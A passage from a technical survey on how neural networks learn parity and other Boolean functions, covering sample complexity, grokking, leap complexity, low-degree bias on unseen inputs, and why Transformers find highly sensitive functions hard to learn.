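The favourable scaling worsens as n grows. In finer-grained tests with 10 to 40 bits and parities of up to eight bits, the median training time first grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, but the exponent increased at larger n. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift too early. Their proof of the gap applies to the initial weights, but ordinary training moves the weights before the network has processed enough examples to distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence about small problems but don't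 show how a fixed learning rate would perform with hundreds of bits.

### Delayed generalization on small datasets

A network trained on a fixed set of parity examples often memorizes them before it learns the parity, which can't happen when every step uses fresh examples. Barak and colleagues trained on far fewer than $n^k$ examples, reusing them many times. In some runs the training error fell to zero while the test error stayed at chance, and the test error fell to zero only much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

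These runs used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so keeps the weights moving after the network has fitted every label. Grokking occurs only at intermediate sample sizes. With more examples, the test error falls along with the training error, and with fewer it never falls.

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) mapped how success depends on dataset size and network width by training 50 networks for each combination of the two. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, and some successful runs showed grokking.

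### Examples, width and time

That result is compatible with the finding that extra width stops saving time, which applies when fresh data is unlimited. Every hidden unit then receives a usable signal eventually, so adding units soon stops helping. With a fixed dataset, most units may never receive a clear signal, and a wider network is more likely to contain one that does.

Edelman and colleagues make this precise by giving each hidden unit only s nonzero input weights at the start. Suppose n = 50, k = 3 and s = 10. About one unit in 163 has all three relevant bits among its ten inputs, and for that unit the problem is as easy as finding three bits among ten. For s well above k, they prove that about $(n/s)^k$ units and $n^2(s/k)^{k-1}$ examples are enough to identify the bits in a constant number of steps. A narrow network with s close to n needs about $n^{k+1}$ examples, while setting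 s close to k reduces this to about $n^2$ but requires on the order of $n^k$ units.

They also restate the statistical query lower bound as a trade-off. For at least one parity, the chance that training learns anything is at most roughly

$$\frac{2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{steps}\times\text{examples}}{\binom nk}.$$

A shortage of one resource can therefore be made up with another, including luck, in the form of repeated runs.

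Barak and colleagues prove that a narrow network can learn a sparse parity from about $n^{k+1}$ examples in total. A kernel needs fewer examples, but the network is far smaller.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that for k = 2, about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where a kernel needs about n². The proof applies to a standard ReLU network whose two layers are trained together with ordinary minibatch SGD on the logistic loss. In the first phase of training, the network's output is close to zero and the hidden units evolve almost independently. Within a unit, the gradient on each relevant weight is proportional to the other relevant weight, so in many units the two grow together exponentially. In the second phase, those units also acquire large output weights, which makes their input weights grow even faster. Only a small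 fraction of the units therefore need to find the two bits.

For general k, Kou and colleagues need about $n^{k-1}$ examples and roughly $2^k$ units. For n = 30, that is 900 times fewer examples than $n^{k+1}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their training differs more from normal practice, with a $z^k$ activation, fixed output weights, and updates that use only the sign of each gradient entry. Entries below a threshold count as zero, which discards most of the noise on irrelevant bits. No comparable theorem covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network for k above 2.

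### One bit at a time

All these costs are for a parity on its own. Degree is a poor guide once the target has other terms. Compare

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4,$$

with the four bits hidden among n. Both functions have degree 4, and a kernel needs on the order of $n^4$ examples for either. But a network can learn the sum one bit at a time, while the product gives no useful signal until the network picks out all four bits together.

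Each staircase term that a hidden unit learns helps it learn the next. The term $x_1$ immediately gives weight 1 a gradient of constant size. As that weight grows, $x_1$ increasingly determines whether the unit is active. The gradient that $x_1x_2$ produces on weight 2 is the $x_1$ coefficient of the unit's threshold function. That coefficient is only about $0.4/\sqrt n$ with starting weights of ±1, but it is close to 1/2 once weight 1 dominates. Later, a unit with large weights on both bits and a suitable bias is active only when $x_1=x_2=+1$. The $x_1x_2$ coefficient of its threshold function is then 1/4, which is the gradient that $x_1x_2x_3$ produces on weight 3. The gradients of 1/2 and 1/4 do not shrink as n grows.

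Sums of this kind are called staircase functions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, define a broader class. A function has the merged-staircase property if its parities can be put in an order in which each one adds at most one bit that no earlier parity contains. For example:

| Function | Merged-staircase property |
|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4$ | Yes |
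| $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | Yes |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ | No, because $x_3x_4$ adds two bits |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | No, because $x_1x_2x_3$ adds two bits |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | No, because it adds three bits |

The second function shows that a staircase does not need a term of every degree. The four single-bit terms already identify all the bits, so the four-bit parity introduces no new ones.

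They prove that the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning with a number of examples proportional to n. The theorem covers wide two-layer networks whose features change during training, with one pass over the data and a target that depends on a fixed number of bits. "Nearly" means that, for any given set of parities, learning can fail only for exceptional choices of the coefficients. Those exceptions include some symmetric functions. The majority of five bits has the property but is symmetric, so the theorem doesn't settle whether networks can learn it from that few examples.

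### Leap complexity

A function without the property can still be much easier than its degree suggests. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how far it falls short. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any parity adds, when its parities $S_1,\dots,S_r$ are in the best possible order:

$$\text{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|.$$

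The merged-staircase property is the case of leap 1, and a single parity of k bits has leap k.

Their main conjecture concerns fully connected networks of polynomial size, trained with the squared error on one fresh example per step. The initial weights must have a distribution that does not change under rotation, and the target must depend on a fixed number of bits. Apart from exceptional coefficients, the network then reaches a small error if and only if the number of steps is at least of order

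$$n^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in one over the error. Each step computes n derivatives for every hidden unit, so the total computing time for a network of bounded size is of order $n^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$.

For targets of degree 8, this gives the following numbers of examples, up to logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
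| $x_1\cdots x_8$ | 8 | $n^8$ | $n^7$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_4+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 4 | $n^8$ | $n^3$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 1 | $n^8$ | $n$ |

One experiment trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 input bits, where the target was the sum of four nested parities of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The terms took roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps. By the same conjecture, the 14-bit parity alone would take about $n^{13}$, or $10^{26}$, steps, which is far too many to run.

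The general conjecture remains unproved. Abbe and colleagues prove the upper bound for Gaussian inputs and particular targets, such as nested products in which every leap is at least 2. They train one layer at a time and keep the weights within fixed bounds. For Boolean inputs, they prove a lower bound of order $n^{\text{Leap}}$ queries, which matches the conjectured total time. This bound applies to learners that receive only noisy correlations between the labels and functions of the input, so it does not strictly cover training on single examples. For Gaussian inputs, the proved lower bound is only $n^{\text{Leap}/2}$. Glasgow's theorem matches the conjectured exponent for one Boolean target of leap 2.

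The exponent may also matter beyond gradient descent. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained three-layer networks on two targets with 50 input bits, one with a higher leap than the other. Gradient descent and a different training algorithm behaved similarly on these targets, but two targets are weak evidence.

### The leap of five unrelated parities

If a target's parities share no bits, no term helps with any other. Take

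$$x_1+x_2x_3+x_4x_5x_6+x_7x_8x_9x_{10}+x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}x_{14}x_{15}.$$

The last parity adds five new bits in any order, so the leap is 5, the same as the degree. The conjecture gives about $n^4$ steps.

The targets of Gorji and colleagues also had one random parity of each degree from 1 to 5, but on only ten bits, so the parities had to overlap. Suppose the draw is as follows:

| Parity | Bits already known | New bits |
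|---|---|---|
| {7} | none | 7 |
| {2, 9} | none | 2, 9 |
| {1, 4, 7} | 7 | 1, 4 |
| {3, 5, 7, 9} | 7, 9 | 3, 5 |
| {1, 2, 6, 8, 10} | 1, 2 | 6, 8, 10 |

Bits 6, 8 and 10 appear only in the five-bit parity, so no other order does better and the leap is 3. Chance overlaps lower the exponent from 4 to 2. The conjecture describes how training time grows with the number of inputs when the number of relevant bits is fixed, so it cannot predict step counts for a ten-bit target that uses every input. But the example shows that degree is a good guide to difficulty for parities with little in common and overstates the difficulty of nested ones.

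### Targets that depend on many bits

Leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits. Once a network has found them, it still has to compute the function, which can be hard if there are many. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a sum of single-bit terms plus a large parity of some of the same bits. Its leap is 1 because the single-bit terms reveal all the relevant bits, but the large parity may still be hard to compute.

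Depth can help a network learn large parities when they are products of a few smaller ones. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study such targets in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. For 16 bits, one such target contains eight parities of two bits, four of four bits, two of eight bits and the full parity. Each of these four degrees has a quarter of the energy. The first layer can learn the pairs, the second can multiply pairs into groups of four, and so on up to the full parity. The network tests only products of terms it has already learned, so it never searches through all the large parities.

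They prove that a network whose depth grows as log n learns such targets in polynomial time, while networks of fixed depth can't even approximate the targets built by this repeated pairing once n is large enough. The lower bound assumes smooth activations and tight limits on the size of the weight matrices, so it does not contradict the one-hidden-layer ReLU network that computes a full parity with large weights. The learning result relies on a special procedure that trains one layer at a time, adjusts one coordinate at a time and discards unneeded terms. It shows that intermediate terms can make even the full parity learnable, but not that ordinary training would learn it this way.

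### Reused batches and other losses

The leap conjecture assumes fresh examples at every step. Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing examples would reduce the number needed only to about $n^{\max(\text{Leap}/2,\,1)}$. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. For many targets with Gaussian inputs, two steps on the same batch, with size proportional to n, make the hidden units clearly correlated with the relevant directions, whatever the leap. In one simulation, the target was a cubic function of one direction in 5,000 dimensions, and the training set had 15,000 examples. The network found the direction after two steps on the same batch but learned nothing from fresh batches.

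The gain comes from how the second step uses the labels. The first step leaves a trace of each example's label in the weights. When the same example returns, the gradient contains nonlinear functions of that label, such as its square. A Boolean target shows why this can help, although the proof is for Gaussian inputs. Let

$$y=x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The label y is uncorrelated with every single bit, but $y^2=2+2x_4$, so its square reveals $x_4$ at once.

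Reusing batches does not help a network learn a single parity. The label y is always ±1, so every function of y has the form a + by. If y is uncorrelated with an input bit, so is every function of y. Dandi and colleagues find that some other targets stay hard for related reasons of symmetry. The leap is therefore a weaker general measure of difficulty when batches are reused, but an isolated parity remains hard.

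Changing the loss can have a similar effect even with fresh examples. The label enters the gradient of the squared error only linearly, but the gradient of the absolute error depends nonlinearly on the label, through whether it is above or below the prediction. In the example above, whether y exceeds 1/2 is correlated with $x_4$, since y is always zero when $x_4=-1$. Dandi and colleagues also cite work in which a smoothed loss lowers the number of examples needed to learn Gaussian targets that depend on a single direction.

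Repeating examples can also help networks learn parities by speeding up optimization. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained multilayer networks and small Transformers on parities of about half the input bits, which are far from sparse. When training was fixed at 10,000 steps, Transformers trained on more distinct examples sometimes ended with lower accuracy. Their training accuracy was also low, so they had learned more slowly, not just generalized worse. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The multilayer networks, by contrast, improved steadily with more data. The nonlinear use of labels can't explain the Transformer result, because parity labels have only two values.

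## What networks infer from incomplete data

When a training set covers only part of the Boolean cube, many functions fit every label, so a network's outputs on the missing inputs also depend on its architecture and training method. Many networks learn a function that fits the labels using terms of the lowest possible degree.

### How low-degree terms imitate missing ones

Over the whole cube, no sum of low-degree parities can reproduce any part of a high-degree one, but on a sample, different parities can overlap. If we multiply the signs of two different parities on each of 200 random examples and average the products, the result is typically about 0.07 in size, whereas the average over the whole cube is 0. This resembles aliasing in sound recording, where a high tone sampled too rarely looks like a low one.

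Each overlap is small, but there are many of them. On ten bits, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 parities have degree 3 or less. Their lists of values normally span 176 of the sample's 200 dimensions, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce about 176/200, or 88%, of a degree-5 parity's variation on the sample. The 210 parities of degree 4 bring the total to 386, which is more than the number of examples, so terms of degree 4 or less can normally match any 200 labels exactly, including those of a degree-5 parity.

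These counts may explain the spurious energy that Gorji and colleagues measured at degrees 2 and 3. Once the network has learned the target's low-degree terms, only the contribution of the missing terms of degrees 4 and 5 remains in the labels. The network can reduce its training error by approximating that contribution with low-degree parities that are not in the target. Of the 176 low-degree parities, 165 have degree 2 or 3, so most of the spurious energy should appear at those degrees. The approximation reduces error on the sample but adds error over the whole cube, which would explain why the error at these degrees first fell and then rose.

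The kernel theory roughly predicts the size of this effect. According to a formula from Simon and colleagues, a parity outside the target acquires an average energy of $L^2E/m$, where L is its learnability and E is the mean squared error over the whole cube. The table applies this formula to the exponential kernel and a target with one parity of each degree from 1 to 5, each with energy 1.

| Degree | Spurious energy, 200 examples | Spurious energy, 400 examples |
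|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 400 examples, terms up to degree 3 can reproduce only 44% of a missing parity, so less of the spurious energy appears at low degrees and more appears at degree 4. Gorji and colleagues' results at larger sample sizes agree qualitatively with this account, since more data put more energy at high degrees but did not stop the late rise in low-degree error. A sharper test would be to train the same network on the target with its degree-4 and degree-5 terms removed. If this account is right, the late rise should almost disappear.

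The same kernel learns low-degree targets well. For the sum of a single-bit term and a two-bit parity, 200 examples give an estimated mean squared error of about 0.003. For a single five-bit parity, the estimate is about 2.8, nearly three times the error of a network that always outputs zero.

### The minimum-degree interpolator

The ambiguity is easier to study when the training set omits only one whole region of the cube. Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk propose a rule for this case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. An interpolator is any function that matches the target on every training input. Of two interpolators, the one with the lower degree profile has less energy at the highest degree where their energies differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the lowest degree profile.

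For any training set, exactly one interpolator has the lowest degree profile. If two different interpolators shared that profile, their average would also fit the data, and its profile would be lower.

Take the target $x_1x_2$ and a training set in which $x_1$ always equals +1. Every interpolator that depends only on these two bits has the form

$$p-p\,x_1+q\,x_2+(1-q)\,x_1x_2.$$

The degree-2 energy is $(1-q)^2$, which is zero when $q=1$. The degree-1 energy is then $p^2+1$, which is smallest when $p=0$, so the minimum-degree interpolator is $x_2$. It fits all the training data but is wrong on every input with $x_1=-1$. If the true function had been $x_2$, the training data would have been identical and this interpolator would have been correct on every input.

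The minimum-degree interpolator, $x_2$, does not have the lowest total energy among functions that fit the data. The function $(x_2+x_1x_2)/2$ also fits and has half the energy. It outputs zero on the unseen inputs, so its mean squared error over the whole cube is 0.5, compared with 2 for $x_2$.

### Proofs, observations and exceptions

The strongest proof covers random-features models. Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest weights, and when the model is wide this amounts to minimizing

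$$\sum_S\frac{\hat f(S)^2}{\mu_{|S|}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the kernel eigenvalue at degree k. For suitable activations, $\mu_k$ shrinks as $n^{-k}$, so each extra degree costs n times as much. As n grows, the model avoids high degrees at any cost in low-degree energy, which is exactly the ordering in the definition. The theorem requires that the target and the unseen region depend on a fixed number of bits.

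At finite $n$, some of the higher-degree term remains. In the example above, the model splits the target into $(1-a)x_2+a\,x_1x_2$, and the sum is smallest when $a=\mu_2/(\mu_1+\mu_2)$. For the exponential kernel, $a$ is about $1/(n+1)$, or 9% on ten bits. The paper calls this remainder leakage.

The other proofs cover linear networks when one bit never changes in training. The network can then represent that bit's contribution through either the bit's own weights or the output bias. If the initial weights are small, the output bias fits most of the contribution first, leaving little for the bit's weights to fit. The paper proves this for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and for two-layer fully connected linear networks under a condition on the initial weights. For deeper fully connected linear networks, it is a conjecture.

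For ordinary nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental. One target on 15 bits was

$$x_1x_2-1.25\,x_2x_3+1.5\,x_1x_3,$$

with training inputs restricted to $x_1x_2x_3=1$. On those inputs, each product of two bits equals the third bit, so single-bit terms fit perfectly. A Transformer with bidirectional attention, in which every position can draw on every other, learned almost exactly the single-bit version. A multilayer perceptron (an ordinary fully connected network) with four hidden layers learned a leakier version, and so did a wide two-layer network whose features change during training. Large learning rates could increase the leakage.

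The same paper reports several exceptions:

- Random features with ReLUs follow the even–odd pattern of their eigenvalues. With $x_1$ fixed at +1 and the target $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_4x_5x_6$, the model replaced the first term with $x_2x_3$. It gave $x_4x_5x_6$ and $x_1x_4x_5x_6$ equal coefficients, because degree 3 has no advantage over degree 4.
- With few irrelevant bits, the bias can vanish. When one bit of a four-bit parity was fixed and the input had no other bits, a Transformer almost recovered the true parity. A few irrelevant bits were enough to bring back the minimum-degree solution.
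- Causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, can break the symmetry between bits. Without position embeddings (the vectors that mark each input's place), two of eight placements of a two-bit parity among 16 bits gave a leakage of about 50%. With position embeddings, the largest leakage was 17%.

Researchers can also use architecture to steer the result deliberately. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained Transformers on the two-bit parity with one of the four combinations missing. Standard Transformers scored 100% on the seen inputs and 0% on the missing combination in all five runs. Adding a trainable attention mask that initially favoured attention between the relevant bits raised accuracy on the missing combination to 100%. That accuracy stayed at 0% when the same pattern was instead built into the initial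 query and key weights, which normally determine attention. Ma and colleagues found that training tends to erase a pattern placed there. The mask had to be designed by hand for each task, so it supplied the information that the data lacked.

### Pointer tasks with a fixed bit

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* tested the low-degree hypothesis earlier on pointer-value retrieval, a task in which some input bits specify which of the others determine the label. In the main experiment, three pointer bits selected one of eight starting positions, and the label was the majority of the three bits starting there, or of fewer bits near the end of the input. The experiment fixed one of the eight non-pointer bits at +1 during training, let it vary at test time, and repeated this for each of the eight.

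A network that learns the low-degree solution treats the fixed bit as +1 on every input. Its output is then wrong exactly when the bit is −1 and flipping it would change the label. Half the mean squared error therefore equals the bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping it changes the label. For a bit in the middle, the pointer selects a window containing it with probability 3/8, and the bit decides that window's majority with probability 1/2. Half the mean squared error is therefore predicted to be 3/16, or about 0.19.

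Averaged over 40 runs, the errors of multilayer perceptrons and Transformers were close to the influence for every bit. As expected, the coefficients of the terms without the fixed bit grew first, and those terms accounted for most of the labels. MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing positions and mixing features, instead learned the constant term and the fixed bit's own term to the same extent, and its error followed the influence only with an offset.

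### Longer inputs

Networks that learn a rule from short inputs often fail on longer ones. For parity, low-degree bias offers a simple explanation. If +1 counts as a blank, the length of an input is q, the number of bits equal to −1. Training on short inputs then means using only those with q ≤ r, for some limit r.

If r = 2, the training labels for q = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −1 and 1, and the quadratic $1-4q+2q^2$ fits all three. Since 2q equals n minus the sum of the bits, this quadratic also has degree 2 in the bits. At q = 3, 4 and 5 it gives 7, 17 and 31, but the true labels are −1, 1 and −1.

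*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* proves that exactly one function of degree r or less fits the training inputs. If the target is a parity of k bits, this function, called the minimum-degree interpolator, has a mean squared error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For 15 bits and r = 10, that bound is about one million, even though the training inputs cover 94% of the cube. The error is so large because the interpolator takes very large values on the remaining 6%.

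Real networks do not necessarily follow it that far. In an experiment on the full parity of 15 bits, a multilayer perceptron put less energy on the full parity and more on low-degree terms as the training inputs became shorter. The change was gradual, as leakage would suggest. Degree curricula use the same bias by lengthening the training inputs in stages.

The architecture also affects which functions count as low-degree. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study training sets in which only the first few positions vary. A random-features model ignores the later positions, so it can generalize to longer inputs only if the target doesn't depend on them. A simplified attention model with a separate embedding for each absolute position likewise keeps interactions with unseen positions at zero. With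 relative position embeddings, all pairs of positions the same distance apart share weights, so the model can extend its rule to longer inputs as long as the training inputs include every distance the rule uses. Chen and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed on every possible target, because the short inputs contain no information about the extra positions.

Experiments on strings of varying length show a similar contrast between parity and simpler rules. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested a majority task and a parity task, each with an adjustable limit on a count. On longer strings, accuracy on the majority task stayed above 96% at every limit. The parity task required an even number of a given letter, up to a maximum of 2k. Accuracy was almost perfect for k = 2 but only 82% to 86% for k between 8 and 32. Half of the negative examples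 broke the parity condition, and half exceeded the maximum. If positives and negatives were equally common, a model that checked only the maximum would have scored 75%.

Low-degree bias can't be the whole explanation for such failures, because some Transformers can't represent parity at long lengths. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) calculates how much of a bounded weight space solves a task exactly at length n. When the task is to return the first symbol, this volume stays roughly constant as n grows. For majority it falls as $1/(n\log n)$, and for parity it is exactly zero beyond a fixed length.

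Long enough training strings remove the ambiguity for Transformers with fixed numerical precision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two such models agree on all strings up to a certain length, not just a sample of them, they agree on every string.

Writing out intermediate results also changes the problem, because each step of a running parity multiplies only two bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh derive an error bound that grows exponentially with the length of the parity when a Transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out the intermediate steps.

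### Recovering hidden variables

Low-degree bias may help networks recover the variables behind their data. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, consider observed bits that are an invertible scrambling of a smaller set of hidden bits. A network can solve each task directly from the observed bits, or first recover the hidden bits and solve every task from those. The complexity of a solution is the total degree of all the functions it computes.

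For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the hidden bits. With many tasks, the network can recover the bits once and reuse them, which can be simpler overall. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many tasks, the simplest solution recovers every hidden bit, up to sign and order, if tasks of low degree in those bits are somewhat more common than they would be by chance. If all tasks are equally common, every invertible encoding has the same average complexity, so the bias toward simplicity doesn't help recover the hidden bits.

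Another setting restricts training to inputs whose hidden bits include at most r values of −1. For certain parity tasks in this setting, the direct low-degree solution has a test error above 1, while a solution built on the recovered hidden bits has zero test error. This requires the hidden bits to lower the task's degree enough.

The theory assumes that training finds the simplest solution, so it shows what a low-degree bias would achieve, but it doesn't show that real networks behave this way. The main theorem also assumes that some tasks have an answer that depends on a single hidden bit, though these tasks can be very rare.

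### Generative models and parity rules

A generative model receives no labels and must infer from examples which outputs are allowed. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples step by step, on images of 36 black or white pixels (*The two clocks and the innovation window*). The pixels formed groups of equal size, each with even parity.

With 4,096 training images, the models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Learning was unreliable for groups of six, and no model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. Regardless of group size, the models began to memorize and reproduce training images after roughly $35N^{1.14}$ steps, where N is the number of training images. For 4,096 images, that is about 460,000 steps.

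Models can fail to learn a hard rule because they memorize the training data first, but more data can prevent this. With 1,024 or 2,048 images, the models memorized first and did not learn the rule for groups of six, but they did learn it from several larger training sets. GPT-style models, which generate one element at a time, showed the same two timescales, one for learning the rule and one for memorizing.

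Wang and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned to generate new valid groups. Most of the models' new images recombined groups from the training set. For groups of up to 12 pixels, this test can't show whether the models learned the rule or memorized the groups, because nearly every valid group already appears among the 4,096 images. For larger groups, the new valid groups were largely due to chance.

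A single parity rule over the whole output is even harder to learn. Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, trained networks on simulated error patterns from a quantum error-correcting code. Every 49-bit pattern had an even number of violated checks. When errors are rare, violated checks tend to occur in nearby pairs, so local patterns reveal the rule, and deeper networks learned it better. Above an error rate of about 11%, the networks matched the local statistics but produced odd and even patterns equally often.

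Their error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned distributions, then stayed at or above log 2, the error that results from spreading probability over twice as many patterns as the rule allows. The training set had 100,000 patterns, but at the highest error rates, where all even patterns are about equally likely, Gaussian elimination could identify the rule from about 60.

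Kumar and colleagues prove that the rule is hard to learn for algorithms whose queries each involve only a few bits. They justify this restriction partly by the simplicity bias that others have observed in networks, so the proof does not explain the bias independently. They also started a recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time, from weights that already produced only even patterns. The difficulty disappeared, which shows that the network could represent the distribution and that the usual random starting weights were the obstacle.

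## Transformers and sensitivity to single input bits

A Transformer combines its input bits by averaging them, and an average over many bits barely changes when one of them flips. The full parity changes sign whenever any bit flips, so a Transformer can compute it only by amplifying very small differences.

Each input bit enters as a token, a vector that encodes the bit's value and position. An attention head scores every position, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors. A small fully connected network then processes the result at each position, and the next layer repeats both steps. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 bits of ±1, flipping one bit moves the average by 0.02. To compute the full parity from this average, the later steps must give opposite answers for values only 0.02 apart. A head can also put nearly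 all its weight on one position, which makes it easy to return the first bit.

Studies of Transformers usually measure simplicity by average sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output, because it is much easier to estimate than the energy at each degree. One flips a random bit of a random input and checks whether the output changes. Ten thousand such trials give the share of flips that change the output to within about half a percentage point, whatever the length of the input. However, average sensitivity gives only the average degree of the energy, not how the energy is spread across degrees. For example, a five-bit parity has an average sensitivity of 5, and so does a function with half its energy at degree 1 and half at degree 9.

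### Transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, 2022) compared Transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read the input one element at a time and update a running memory. They first measured the average sensitivity of networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit inputs. For comparison, a function of n bits whose outputs are chosen by coin toss has an average sensitivity of about n/2. When the random weights were large, the Transformers clustered at very low sensitivities, while the LSTMs were higher but still below n/2. With the usual initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the Transformers were somewhat lower.

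They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Average sensitivity rose gradually in both during training but ended much lower in the Transformers. The labels have no pattern to learn, and the training set is a tiny fraction of the trillion or so possible strings, so the final sensitivity reflects how each architecture labels strings it wasn't trained on.

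Low sensitivity helps when some training labels are wrong. In a parity of four bits among 40, an input shares its label with 36 of its 40 neighbours, the inputs that differ from it by one bit. To memorize a wrong label, a network must give that input a different output from those 36, which raises the sensitivity there from 4 to 36. With 10% of the labels wrong, Transformers learned a range of functions of a few bits almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalized poorly.

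The ranking reverses for the full parity. An LSTM needs to store only one bit, which it flips whenever it reads a −1, and LSTMs learn this easily and generalize to longer inputs. But they generally fail on a parity of four bits once the input has more than about 20 bits. A function with an average sensitivity of n can therefore be easier for an LSTM to learn than one with an average sensitivity of 4.

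### From sensitive outputs to sharp minima

Transformers can represent the full parity but have trouble learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss. Hahn and Rofin prove that when inputs are long, any weights that compute a highly sensitive function stop computing it after a tiny random change.

Attention averages over positions, so if the weights are bounded and nothing rescales the vectors, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. This bound is too strict because it would also rule out returning the first bit, which Transformers learn well. Hahn and Rofin therefore prove a finer bound that holds for most inputs and allows the attention scores in the first layer to grow with n.

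Next comes layer normalization, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the coordinates are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny and the layer magnifies small differences enormously. Earlier work by David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this effect to build a Transformer that computes parity at every length. Hahn and Rofin define the blowup of an input as the product, over the layers, of 1 plus the largest magnification in that layer. They prove that

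$$C\times\text{average of blowup}^2\ \ge\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{\text{number of heads}}{n},$$

where C depends on the size of the weights but not on n. For the full parity, the first term on the right is about 5 at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000, so either the weights or the blowup must grow with the length of the input. For majority it is about 0.4 and 0.3, which demands nothing.

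The last step is to change the weights randomly. A large blowup requires all the coordinates of some vector to be almost equal, but the random change pushes them in different directions, so in a wide network they are very unlikely to stay almost equal. The blowup then falls to a moderate size, and by the inequality above, the average sensitivity must fall too.

The Fourier expansion shows how much damage this does. The squared coefficient on the full parity can't exceed the average sensitivity divided by n. If the disturbed network's average sensitivity is small compared with n, its output is nearly orthogonal to the parity, and its mean squared error is close to 1 or higher. In general, Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For a network with outputs of ±1, they prove that in the limit of long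 inputs

$$\text{sharpness}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}-\text{a term that shrinks exponentially with the width},$$

however small the movement. The proof requires the width to be more than 12 times the number of layers, which holds for typical language models.

This result applies to a single known function, unlike the counting arguments for unknown parities. The bound is close to 1 for the full parity and close to 1/2 for a parity of half the bits. For a parity of four bits it is 4/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why sparse parities are hard to learn, since the hard part there is finding the relevant bits.

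Experiments at input lengths from 4 to 30 bits fit the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on the full parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with ten runs for each function and length. Among the runs that learned their function, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other three functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. When the model wrote out the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

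The same reasoning suggests how Transformers generalise to inputs left out of training. Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on 128, 256 or 512 inputs of random ten-bit functions and recorded the outputs on all 1,024 inputs. These completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New Transformers trained on the completed functions also had flatter minima than those trained on the originals. If training favours flat minima, Transformers should therefore favour low-sensitivity completions, much as other networks favour the minimum-degree interpolator.

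That condition matters because the theorem describes the loss, not the path training takes through it. The proof also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and it gives no input length at which the effect should begin.

### Inputs that no single flip can change

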